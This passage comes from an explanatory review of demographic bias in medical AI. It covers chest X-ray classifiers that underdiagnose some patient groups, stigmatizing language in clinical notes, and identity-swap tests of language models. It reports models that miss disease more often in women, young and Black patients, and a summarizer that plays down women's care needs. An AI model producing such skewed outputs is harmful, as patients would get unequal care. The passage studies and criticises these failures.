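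For MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the labeling software marks each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Like earlier researchers, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues treated everything except "positive" as negative. An image with no positive condition gets the label "no finding".

If a radiologist overlooks a small patch of pneumonia in a young woman's lung, the report won't mention it, and her image enters the training data as an example of a healthy chest. The same happens if the radiologist suspects pneumonia but isn't sure. Each image keeps the label from its own report, even if an X-ray taken a month later shows obvious disease. If doctors miss disease more often in one group, the result is label bias, as in the care-management score that predicted cost.

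Research cited by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues gives some reason to expect such differences. It found that doctors missed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in White patients. The labeling software may also add errors, and as of 2021 nobody had checked whether it was equally accurate for every group.

### Who gets a false "no finding"

The researchers compared groups by their underdiagnosis rate:

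underdiagnosis rate = (ill patients whom the software reports as "no finding") ÷ (all ill patients),

where "ill" means that the labels list at least one condition. This is the false-negative rate for disease in general. The models received only the images, and one threshold applied to everybody.

In MIMIC-CXR, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. It was higher for Hispanic women than for White women, for example, and highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The Boston hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients who had been in intensive care, so those comparisons leave out about 100,000 X-rays.

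The other two collections did not record race or insurance for this study, but they did record age and sex:

| Collection | Sex with more missed disease | Age group with most missed disease |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Women | 20 to 40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Men | Over 80 |
| All three combined | Women | Under 20 |

The supplement to *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, reports only a slight difference between women and men in CheXpert. ChestX-ray14 may differ from the other datasets because the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying, and few of its patients were over 80.

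In MIMIC-CXR, the groups whose disease was missed more often had fewer false alarms. If the models were simply worse for these groups, both kinds of error would be more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, and perhaps amplifying a bias already present in the labels.

The software misses a larger share of illness in women and young patients, but when it reported "no finding," these patients were less likely than men and older patients to be ill. For young patients, this is because they are less often ill to begin with.

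### Could the data alone produce the gaps?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), of Imperial College London, replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not show why the gaps arose, or even that the models were biased. They first compared how common disease was in each group. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of White, Asian and Black women over 40 had the label "no finding". Among women under 40, the share was 14% to 15% for White and Asian women and 21% for Black women.

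A single threshold can turn that difference into an underdiagnosis gap even if every label is right. Suppose a certain kind of almost normal-looking X-ray is five times as common among healthy people as among ill people. In a group where 92% are ill, the odds of illness are 92 to 8, or 11.5. Dividing by five gives 2.3, so a patient with this kind of image has a 70% chance of being ill. In a group where 79% are ill, the same calculation gives 43%. If the threshold is 50%, the software will catch every ill patient with such an image in the first group and miss every one in the second. It will also raise fewer false alarms in the second group, which is the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as evidence of selective underdiagnosis.

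The test data are a second problem. The researchers had split each collection at random, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill and radiologists missed 20 of them. A classifier that copies the radiologists perfectly will miss the same 20, but the test labels mark only the 80 whom the radiologists caught as ill, so its measured underdiagnosis rate is zero. A classifier that finds all 100 also has a measured rate of zero, but its 20 extra correct diagnoses are counted as false alarms.

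The labels also contain errors. When radiologists checked some of the CheXpert labels, the labeling software's F1 score for "no finding" was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of "no finding" labels that are correct with the share of true "no finding" cases that the software labels correctly.

Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist, that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of these points in their published reply, including those about disease prevalence, biased training data and the labeling software. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models.

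The objection weakens the explanation more than the warning. If a hospital used one of these models at that threshold, young patients with disease would be more likely to get a false "no finding", whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Reweighting the data or moving the threshold can handle differences in prevalence. If the cause is doctors' missed diagnoses, Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the best and perhaps only remedy is for experts to relabel the images. The prevalence argument fits the age gap better than the racial gap, at least in CheXpert, where the share of women over 40 with no finding hardly varied by race. The racial gaps came from MIMIC-CXR, though, so the CheXpert figures can't settle whether prevalence explains them.

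*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples the MIMIC-CXR test images so that the groups are equally represented and differences in disease prevalence don't distort comparisons between groups, but this cannot correct wrong labels.

### Reading race from an X-ray

The classifiers did not receive the patient's race, but they may have been able to infer it. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Other papers usually cite the 2022 journal version, which lists Judy Gichoya first.

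The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the model gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. On chest X-rays, the models reached 0.95 to 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied their training images and 0.96 to 0.98 at other hospitals. Models trained on other images reached 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.84 for mammograms.

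The team then tried to find out what the models were detecting. Body mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.55, and the AUC for the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61. The models' AUC was still 0.94 or higher after the team removed bone density information from the X-rays. The models could also predict race from cropped and noisy images, and no single part of the body explained the result.

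In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists with more than ten years' experience to judge the race of 480 patients from their chest X-rays. The radiologists did only marginally better than guessing. A doctor who reviews the software's diagnoses therefore cannot tell from the image that the software works differently for Black patients.

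Banerjee and colleagues also took a model trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The resulting model reached an AUC of 0.86, so a model can pick up information about race while learning to detect disease.

That does not prove that the diagnosis uses this information. A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, and its last layer computes a disease score as a weighted sum of them. Suppose there are only two numbers: h₁, which rises with the amount of fluid around the lungs, and h₂, which is higher on average in Black patients. If the disease score is 3h₁ + 0·h₂, a new last layer can predict race from h₂, but h₂ has no effect on the diagnosis. If the score is 3h₁ − h₂, Black patients need more fluid on average than White patients to reach the same score. The experiment with the new last layer would give the same result in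 both cases.

### Testing whether the diagnosis uses it

If models use race, sex or age as a shortcut, those that contain more information about that trait should tend to have larger gaps in their errors between groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* with 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR using different methods and settings. The models covered four labels: "no finding", fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart.

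The gaps reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Models whose features better predicted age tended to have larger age gaps for "no finding" (correlation 0.82). The same pattern held for race and fluid around the lungs (0.71) and for sex and collapsed lung (0.59).

These correlations are consistent with a shortcut, but some other difference between the models could have affected both quantities. Changing a model and measuring the effect gives better evidence. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased sex, race and age from the features of existing models, so that no weighted sum of the features could recover these attributes in the data used for the erasure. The underdiagnosis gaps between age groups then shrank, which suggests that the age information had contributed to them. The experiment provides less evidence about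 race. More complicated combinations of the features may still have contained some of the erased information.

Age is also less clearly a shortcut, since many diseases are more common in older people. Yang and colleagues point out that some demographic differences cause disease directly, as sex does in breast cancer, and that a model should then use them to the extent that the causal effect justifies. They think race may indirectly affect the conditions they studied, for instance through poverty. That link can change from one city or decade to the next.

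### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

The same team tried several ways of removing the shortcuts. Some gave more weight to groups where the model performed poorly. Others used adversarial training, in which a second model learns to predict the patient's group from the first model's features, while the first learns features that make this prediction fail. With ordinary training, the false-negative rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. The best corrected models closed that gap with about the same AUC for detecting an enlarged heart.

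The correction had drawbacks even though the AUC did not change. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in their error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with correlations of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. This conflict is to be expected when disease is more common in one group, given the proofs by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The fairer models also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, a measure that falls when more of the positive results are wrong.

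The correction also might not work in other locations. When the researchers tested the Boston models on images from elsewhere, the most accurate models in Boston were usually the most accurate there too, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three others they had a weak tendency to be fairer.

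One model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" underdiagnosed women and men there at almost identical rates. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points that nobody could have seen in the Stanford results.

Developers who have data from only one hospital can still improve their chances of building a model that is fair at other hospitals. The team compared ways of choosing a model using only the original data, then measured the gaps between patient groups on five outside collections. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training gave the best average result. There is less evidence on race than on age and sex, because only the Boston and Stanford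 collections included race.

This makes a manufacturer's fairness test a weak guarantee for a hospital that buys the software. When the study appeared in 2024, the FDA relied on the manufacturer's assessment of clinical AI models and did not require outside testing. By May of that year it had authorized 882 devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. In the same article, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test outside models on their own patients and, if they have enough data, to train models themselves.

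### Models that learn from images and reports together

Newer systems can learn without disease labels. A vision-language model learns to match X-rays with the full text of the reports that accompany them. To look for pneumonia, a user has the model compare an image with two sentences, one stating that the patient has pneumonia and one stating that the patient doesn't. The model can still learn bias from the reports if they fail to mention a disease that the patient has.

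In a 2025 study, Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, a vision-language model trained on MIMIC-CXR. On 666 Stanford images, it detected three conditions about as well as radiologists or better, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.94. But its false-negative rates differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did, especially between White men and Black women.

Radiologists labeled the 666 images in this comparison by looking at them, so the result doesn't depend on labels that software extracted from reports. This answers part of the objection that Bernhardt and colleagues raised, though differences in prevalence could still affect the result. The sample is also small. Black women account for 2.6% of the whole Stanford collection, and at that rate the test would include about 17 images of them, only some showing any given disease.

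The researchers also ran larger tests on 48 findings in PadChest, a Spanish collection. Each finding had at least 100 cases, and CheXzero detected it reasonably well. False-negative rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of the findings, and by more than 20 points between young adults and people over 80 for 45 of them.

Adding the patient's demographics to the text given to the model, as in "the female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for "no finding" and for cloudy areas in the lung, but not for pneumonia. The team also compared CheXzero with an ordinary classifier of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on the Boston test images, but the ordinary classifier generally had smaller gaps elsewhere, so a hospital that compared them only on the Boston images would probably have chosen the wrong one.

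### Finding shortcuts before training

Models may also use shortcuts other than race, sex and age. *Drop the shortcuts*, a 2024 study, cites earlier work by DeGrave and colleagues in which models for detecting COVID-19 may have relied on markers in the X-ray image instead of the lungs. Its own remedy, altering the training images in various ways, made it harder for models to detect race and other characteristics and improved fairness.

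Another approach is to check the data for bias before anyone trains a model on it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed an auditing tool called G-AUDIT that does this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026). It tests an attribute's "utility", or whether it helps predict the label, and its "detectability", or whether a model can detect it in the data. An attribute with both is dangerous. In one set of medical images, the tool ranked image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks.

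Even a seemingly harmless attribute like image size can indicate which hospital an image came from. The article gives the example of skin photographs taken with different cameras at a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic's photographs often include a ruler, so a model may learn to associate rulers and a certain image quality with cancer. It would then do badly on a phone photograph taken at home. An audit like this doesn't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change the model, but it can only check recorded attributes.

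### What smaller gaps cost

Some recent work reports smaller gaps with no loss of overall accuracy. *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps*, a Yesil Science news item from August 2026, describes a paper in *npj Digital Medicine* by Yupeng Zhang, Adam Dunn, Usman Naseem and Jinman Kim. Their method, CMAC-MMD, trains a classifier to make diagnoses with similar confidence in every subgroup, and needs no demographic information once the classifier is in use.

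The team tested the method on skin lesions and on eye photographs for glaucoma, so the results may not hold for chest X-rays. For skin lesions, the gap between subgroups in the share of disease detected fell from 50 points to 26, and the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. For glaucoma, the gap fell from 41 points to 31, and the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72. These are real improvements, but a 26-point gap is still very large. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which was worse in the fairer X-ray models of 2024.

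A hospital can also keep the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. This would equalize the underdiagnosis rates, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw several problems with it. Staff would need to know each patient's group, and people don't always describe their race in the same way. The number of groups also grows quickly when characteristics are combined. The two sexes, five age ranges, six racial categories and three types of insurance in MIMIC-CXR would require 180 thresholds, many of them based on a handful of patients.

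Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, used a simpler rule. They kept one threshold per disease for all patients, but for rare findings they chose it to miss as few cases as possible in the worst-off group, provided that a minimum share of the flags was right. They tried this on MIMIC-CXR and on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, with these results:

| Collection | Threshold for rare findings | Rare findings missed | Flags per 100 studies |
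|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Standard | 86.6% | 6.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | At least 10% of flags right | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | At least 5% of flags right | 74.1% | 19.3 |
| VinDr-CXR | Standard | 47.1% | 4.9 |
| VinDr-CXR | At least 10% of flags right | 31.3% | 18.2 |
| VinDr-CXR | At least 5% of flags right | 26.9% | 38.9 |

With the 5% rule, the false-negative rate in the worst-off racial group in MIMIC-CXR fell from 94.5% to 88.0%, and in the worst-off insurance group from 90.2% to 81.9%. Both rates are still very high. The Vietnamese results look better, but that test had only 56 rare findings in total.

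The additional flags make more work for radiologists. The MIMIC-CXR test images contained about 3.7 rare findings per 100. If the improvement was similar for each of these findings, the 5% rule caught roughly one more finding for every 28 additional flags. The 10% rule achieved almost half the improvement with three or four additional flags per extra finding. Whether 28 is too many depends on how dangerous the missed disease is and how long a radiologist takes to dismiss a false alarm.

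## Stereotypes in medical records and in software that reads them

X-ray classifiers learn from what radiologists wrote about an image. Clinicians also write about the patient, including what the patient told them, how the patient behaved and whether they took their medicine. A doctor who believes a stereotype may put it into these notes, where the next doctor reads it. Software that learns from medical records or summarizes them can pick it up too.

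### False beliefs about pain

Samuel Cartwright, the physician who claimed that Black people's lungs held less air, also wrote that a disease made them insensitive to pain during punishment. Some such beliefs have survived. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, asked 222 White medical students and residents (doctors training in a specialty) to judge 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people. Eleven statements were false, and about half the participants rated at least one of these as possibly, probably or definitely true. The table gives the percentage who did so for three of the false statements.

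| False statement about Black people | First-year students | Second-year students | Third-year students | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their skin is thicker | 40% | 42% | 22% | 25% |
| Their blood clots more quickly | 29% | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| Their nerve endings are less sensitive | 8% | 14% | 0% | 4% |

Because the figures count answers of "possibly true", many of these people may have been unsure rather than convinced. The average participant accepted about 12% of the false statements.

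Each participant also read two invented cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone, in which one patient was Black and the other White. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. The researchers counted a recommendation as accurate if it was a narcotic such as oxycodone, which most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted would have prescribed.

Participants who held more false beliefs than average (one standard deviation above the mean) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to recommend an accurate treatment for the Black patient. Participants with fewer false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and the accuracy of their treatment recommendations did not differ significantly by the patient's race. The group as a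 whole therefore showed no significant racial bias in its pain ratings.

Participants with more false beliefs, such as that Black patients have thick skin, gave the White patient higher pain ratings, but their ratings of the Black patient were hardly different from other participants'. They may have had extra sympathy for White patients, rather than taking Black patients' pain less seriously.

Hoffman and colleagues did not change anyone's beliefs, so their experiment cannot show that the beliefs caused the difference in treatment. The treatment result was also borderline (P of 0.05 to 0.06) in two statistical models commonly used for yes-or-no outcomes. An earlier study of emergency patients with broken limbs provides more direct evidence that Black patients get less pain relief. In that study, 57% of Black patients and 74% of White patients received painkillers, although the two groups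 reported similar pain.

### Counting negative words in charts

For *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) read 600 notes by 138 physicians and found five ways the physicians expressed negative feelings about patients, including disapproving of them, casting doubt on what they said and stereotyping them. Later studies used software to count such language in many more notes.

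In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) analyzed 40,113 "history and physical" notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical center. These notes explain why a patient has come, summarize their history and set out a plan. The researchers looked for 15 descriptors, such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refuse". Such words don't always describe a patient negatively, since a surgeon may use a "non-compliant balloon", so the team labeled 6,818 sentences by hand and trained a model to tell negative uses from positive and irrelevant ones.

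About 8% of patients had at least one negative descriptor in their notes. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, insurance, illness and other characteristics, the odds that a note contained one were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). For example, if 4% of notes about White patients contained a negative descriptor, that odds ratio would mean 9.6% of notes about similar Black patients did.

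Insurance and marital status mattered as well as race. The odds were 2.66 times as high for patients on Medicaid as for those with private insurance, and 2.12 times as high for unmarried patients as for married ones. The odds were much lower in outpatient clinics, where doctors may know their patients better and have more time.

*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) covered 48,651 admission notes on 29,783 patients at another academic hospital. The researchers took their word lists mostly from published guidelines on how to write about diabetes, drug use and pain. The last column of the table gives the adjusted difference between notes about Black and White patients.

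| Notes | Containing listed language | Black minus White, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2.5% | 0.67 (0.15 to 1.18) |
| Patients with diabetes | 6.9% | 2.11 (0.47 to 3.74) |
| Patients with substance use disorder | 3.4% | 2.16 (0.77 to 3.55) |
| Patients with chronic pain | 0.7% | 1.00 (0.24 to 1.77) |

Such language hardly clustered by author, so a few prejudiced clinicians could not explain these differences. The gap for all patients is about 27% in relative terms, far smaller than the gap in Chicago. The word lists may explain part of that difference. Himmelstein and colleagues did not check context, so they counted "adherence" and "compliance" even when a doctor was praising a patient.

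It is hard to say how common stigmatizing language is overall. The second study flagged only 1,197 notes, which is difficult to reconcile with the 25,899 uses of "failure", one of its listed words, in its table. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a later study that found such language in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on the type of note. Because these figures depend so much on which words a study counts, comparisons between groups within one study are more useful.

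Even a sound comparison can't show whether the words were accurate. Some patients do refuse treatment, and the next doctor may need to know. The researcher Somnath Saha points out in Undark's *The Invisible Effect Medical Notes Could Have on Care* (2023) that a doctor who doesn't know a patient has been skipping a drug may prescribe too much of it. If Black patients more often cannot afford their medicine, "noncompliant" will appear more often in their notes even if every doctor uses the word the same way. The word would still imply that patients were at fault for a problem they could not control.

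Word counts also cannot easily separate racism from other prejudices. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) examines an inherited blood disease that causes attacks of severe pain and, in the United States, mostly affects Black people. Patients with the disease had 2.46 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with other Black patients, but similar odds to people with opioid use disorder. The researchers suggest that the bias may have more to do with opioid use than with race, though most of the sickle cell patients it affects are Black.

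In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds than White patients of having stigmatizing language in their notes, but also 1.19 times the odds of having language that showed respect for their choices.

### The same patient in different words

In 2018, Anna Goddu and colleagues tested whether the wording of a patient's medical record affects care. They gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to the emergency department in pain. The notes were worded differently but were meant to contain the same medical facts.

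According to a summary by Joule, a company owned by the Canadian Medical Association, the neutral note described a man who had 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needed opioids for them, while the stigmatizing note described him as "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". The stigmatizing note also used "refuses" for his response to the oxygen mask, where the neutral note used "is not tolerating". The researchers took the stigmatizing phrases from real records.

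Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the patient, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose less aggressive pain treatment, averaging 4.7 rather than 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7.

Because the researchers assigned the notes at random, the difference between the notes must have caused these effects, but tone may not fully explain them. "8 to 10 pain crises per year" gives a medical reason for the visits, while "in our ED frequently" does not. The stigmatizing note also had about 20 such changes, probably more than most real notes contain. More than half of its readers thought its author had a negative attitude toward the patient, so noticing the bias did not reliably protect them from it.

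A more recent trial found a smaller effect. In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 366 medical students to a stigmatizing or a neutral description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. The stigmatizing version led to less effective treatment choices, but wording explained only 1.3% of the variation in students' choices. Students who had learned more about addiction tended to choose better treatments.

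### Copied notes and the models trained on them

A doctor's phrase can remain in a patient's record for years because clinicians copy old notes into new ones. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined more than 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted a word as copied if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was copied. The share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020.

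Nearly half of the copied text came from a different author, so about 23% of all the text repeated someone else's words. Some of it probably came from shared templates. Steinkamp and colleagues did not examine stigmatizing phrases separately, so clinicians may copy them more or less often than other text. But a reader who sees "noncompliant" in six notes may think that six clinicians reached that judgment independently, even if five of them copied it.

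Copying can also affect software that learns from notes. Many language models learn by predicting hidden words from the words around them. If two words often appear together in the notes, the model learns to predict one from the other. Each copy of a sentence counts as another example unless the developers remove duplicates.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, tested an early model of this kind. They started with SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on about 2 million notes from a Boston hospital. To measure what it had learned about sex, they used sentences such as "this is a 82 yo [blank] with a discharge diagnosis of htn", where "htn" means high blood pressure. For each male or female word that could fill the blank, they calculated

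score = log[(probability of the word when the sentence names the condition) ÷ (probability when the condition is hidden)].

A positive score means that naming the condition makes the word more likely. Before the model trained on the notes, the average scores for high blood pressure were almost the same for male words (0.41) and female words (0.44). Afterward, they were 0.44 for male words and −0.40 for female words, so the model had learned to associate the condition with men. High blood pressure is about equally common in women and men, and 56% of the hospital's patients whose notes mentioned it were men. The number of medical topics with a significant difference between male and female words rose from two to seven, out of eight.

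In the paper's best-known example, the software was given a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent". It predicted that a White patient would go to a hospital and a Black patient to prison. This was the original SciBERT, before it had been trained on any of the hospital's notes, so those notes can't be the source of the stereotype.

Zhang and colleagues also used the model trained on notes to predict deaths and diagnoses in 57 tasks. False-negative rates differed significantly between women and men in 13 tasks, and eight of those differences favored men. All seven significant differences for Hispanic patients disadvantaged them, as did four of the five for Black patients. The results do not show that stigmatizing words caused these gaps. As with the X-ray classifiers, differences in how common each disease was could have contributed, and the labels came from hospital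 billing codes, which may be biased.

The team then tried adversarial training to remove information about sex from the model. The number of tasks with a significant gap between women and men fell only from 13 to 9, and a new classifier could still recover the patients' sex. The researchers warned that such methods may hide bias instead of removing it.

### Summaries that play down women's needs

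Newer language models also write parts of the record. Social care records can cover decades, so councils in Britain have begun using language models to summarize them for staff who decide how much help a person gets. An accurate summary can still be unfair if it leaves out more of one group's problems than another's.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used an identity-swap test, which gives a system the same case several times and changes only the person's race, sex or other identity. He took real descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council and created a second version of each with the sex changed. He left out cases that would not make sense for the other sex, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing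 29,616 summaries.

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, showed no significant differences between women and men in themes or word choice. Two models from 2019, BART and T5, showed some. Google's Gemma, also from 2024, showed the most. It used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men. The word "unable" appeared 373 times in summaries about men and 276 times in those about women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. The table gives examples from Gemma's summaries of matching records.

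| Record about a man | Same record about a woman |
|---|---|
| He is "unable to access the community" | She "is able to manage her daily activities" despite her mobility and memory problems |
| He was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | She had "subsequent health complications" |
| He has a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | She is "independent and able to maintain her personal care" |

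Software that scored the tone of the summaries rated Gemma's descriptions of women as more positive. Because care services go to people with greater needs, a positive summary may lead to a woman getting less help than she otherwise would. An auditor looking for insults would instead have thought that the model favored women.

Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men. He searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across the output of all four models, so the gap came mostly from leaving out women's problems.

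The study did not test whether care workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries, and an in-person assessment might correct a misleading summary. The records were also only 200 to 500 words long. Google and Meta have since released newer models, and earlier research found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia text. A council therefore cannot assume that a model that did well elsewhere will be fair on the council's own records.

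### Software that drafts notes or corrects their language

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to check. *Beyond Time Saved* proposes a framework for evaluating them that includes whether they increase, reduce or change the stigmatizing language already found in records. No one seems to have published a measurement of this yet. Most evaluations have covered English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of 710 visits in which the AI's notes were about as good as those of human scribes. However, a complete and well-organized note can still contain insulting language about the patient.

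An AI scribe could make notes more respectful, since it works from what people said in the room, and few doctors call patients noncompliant to their faces. But if a patient says she skipped her pills because she couldn't afford them, a model that learned from older notes might write "noncompliant with medication" and omit the reason. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* warns that AI-written notes can repeat biases in the human text the models learned from.

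The same kind of software can search for stigmatizing language and suggest alternatives. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is a plan to test such a system with home-care staff. For *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) assembled 754 annotated notes for testing detectors. About half the notes are on patients whose gender differs from traditional categories.

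Sometimes a stigmatizing phrase is simpler to fix because it comes from a template. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* describes a search of 93,107 notes in the largest city-run hospital system in the United States. The system is now replacing phrases such as "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in its most-used templates. Each correction changes every later note that uses the template, whatever the clinician thinks of the patient.

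Rewriting a clinician's sentences is riskier. A doctor who worries about being flagged may leave out something important. Rewriting could also hide evidence of poor treatment. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient "claims" to be in severe pain and is probably "drug seeking", and gives her nothing for it. If software changes this to "reports severe pain", the next doctor gets a fairer description, but if the patient later complains, the record no longer shows why she was denied pain relief. A hospital that counted negative descriptors would also appear to improve, even if its doctors treated patients as before.

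Hospitals could avoid much of this by keeping the original text where investigators and patients can find it and showing clinicians the corrected version. Steinkamp and colleagues propose a similar approach for copied notes, in which clinicians update a shared document that keeps a history of every change. Correcting a phrase there would replace it for everyone who opens the current record, instead of leaving copies in dozens of older notes.

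## Language models that change their advice with a patient's identity

Besides summarizing records, language models answer medical questions. Patients ask them whether to go to the emergency room, and doctors ask them which illnesses to consider or which tests to order. OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its January 2026 launch, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). If the advice changes when a patient is described as Black, female or homeless, people with the same symptoms may get different care.

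### What models learn from text and from tuning

A large language model first learns associations by predicting words, much as the model trained on hospital notes did, but from far more text, including websites and textbooks. Sarcoidosis, for example, is a disease that inflames the lungs and other organs. If most published descriptions of it are about Black women, the model will give "Black woman" a high probability when writing about sarcoidosis, and give sarcoidosis a higher probability when the patient is a Black woman.

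This is partly correct, because Black women do have a higher risk of the disease. But the model learns from how often people write something, and that also depends on outdated formulas, doctors' prejudices and which patients researchers choose to describe. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing in this training checks the quality of the research.

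Developers then tune the model by having people rate its answers and training it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Raters will probably mark down openly racist answers, so tuning can suppress them. But raters see only a sample of possible questions, and they may have biases of their own.

A simplified formula shows how tuning can weaken an association or reverse it. Let the log-odds that a model recommends urgent care be

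log-odds = s + a + t,

where s depends on the symptoms, a is the effect of a group label learned from text, and t is the change that tuning makes to that effect. Take a patient whose symptoms alone give even odds (s = 0), and let a be −0.4. Without tuning, the label lowers the chance of an urgent recommendation from 50% to 40%. If t is 0.4, the effect disappears. If t is 0.7, the chance rises to 57%, and the bias now runs the other way. Tuning can also remove an association from the answers to one question and leave it in the answers to another.

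### What an identity-swap test can establish

An identity-swap test, like Rickman's test of care summaries, changes only the patient's stated identity, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from that label. The label's effect is harder to isolate in real patients' records, because Black and White patients also differ in income, past care and many other factors.

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same case can get two different answers. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating each case. They can also count how often the changes favor each group, since random changes should favor each about equally often.

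The test doesn't show which answer is right. Lower abdominal pain has different possible causes in women and men, so a model should change its answer there. Race can also be relevant when the risk of a disease really differs, as Manski argued about screening. A change is unjustified only if it doesn't match a real difference in risk or treatment benefit. Researchers therefore try to choose cases where identity should not matter, or check whether the changes make the answers more accurate.

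A model can give the same advice when only a patient's stated identity changes and still treat real patients unequally. The word "Black" might not affect its advice, while a medication, an insurance plan or a phrase in the notes that is more common among Black patients might. Passing one kind of test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) found that when switching a patient's sex changed DeepSeek-V3.1's urgency rating, the woman got the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. Yet the model's ratings were almost equally well calibrated against actual hospital admissions for both sexes.

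### Chatbots and GPT-4 in 2023

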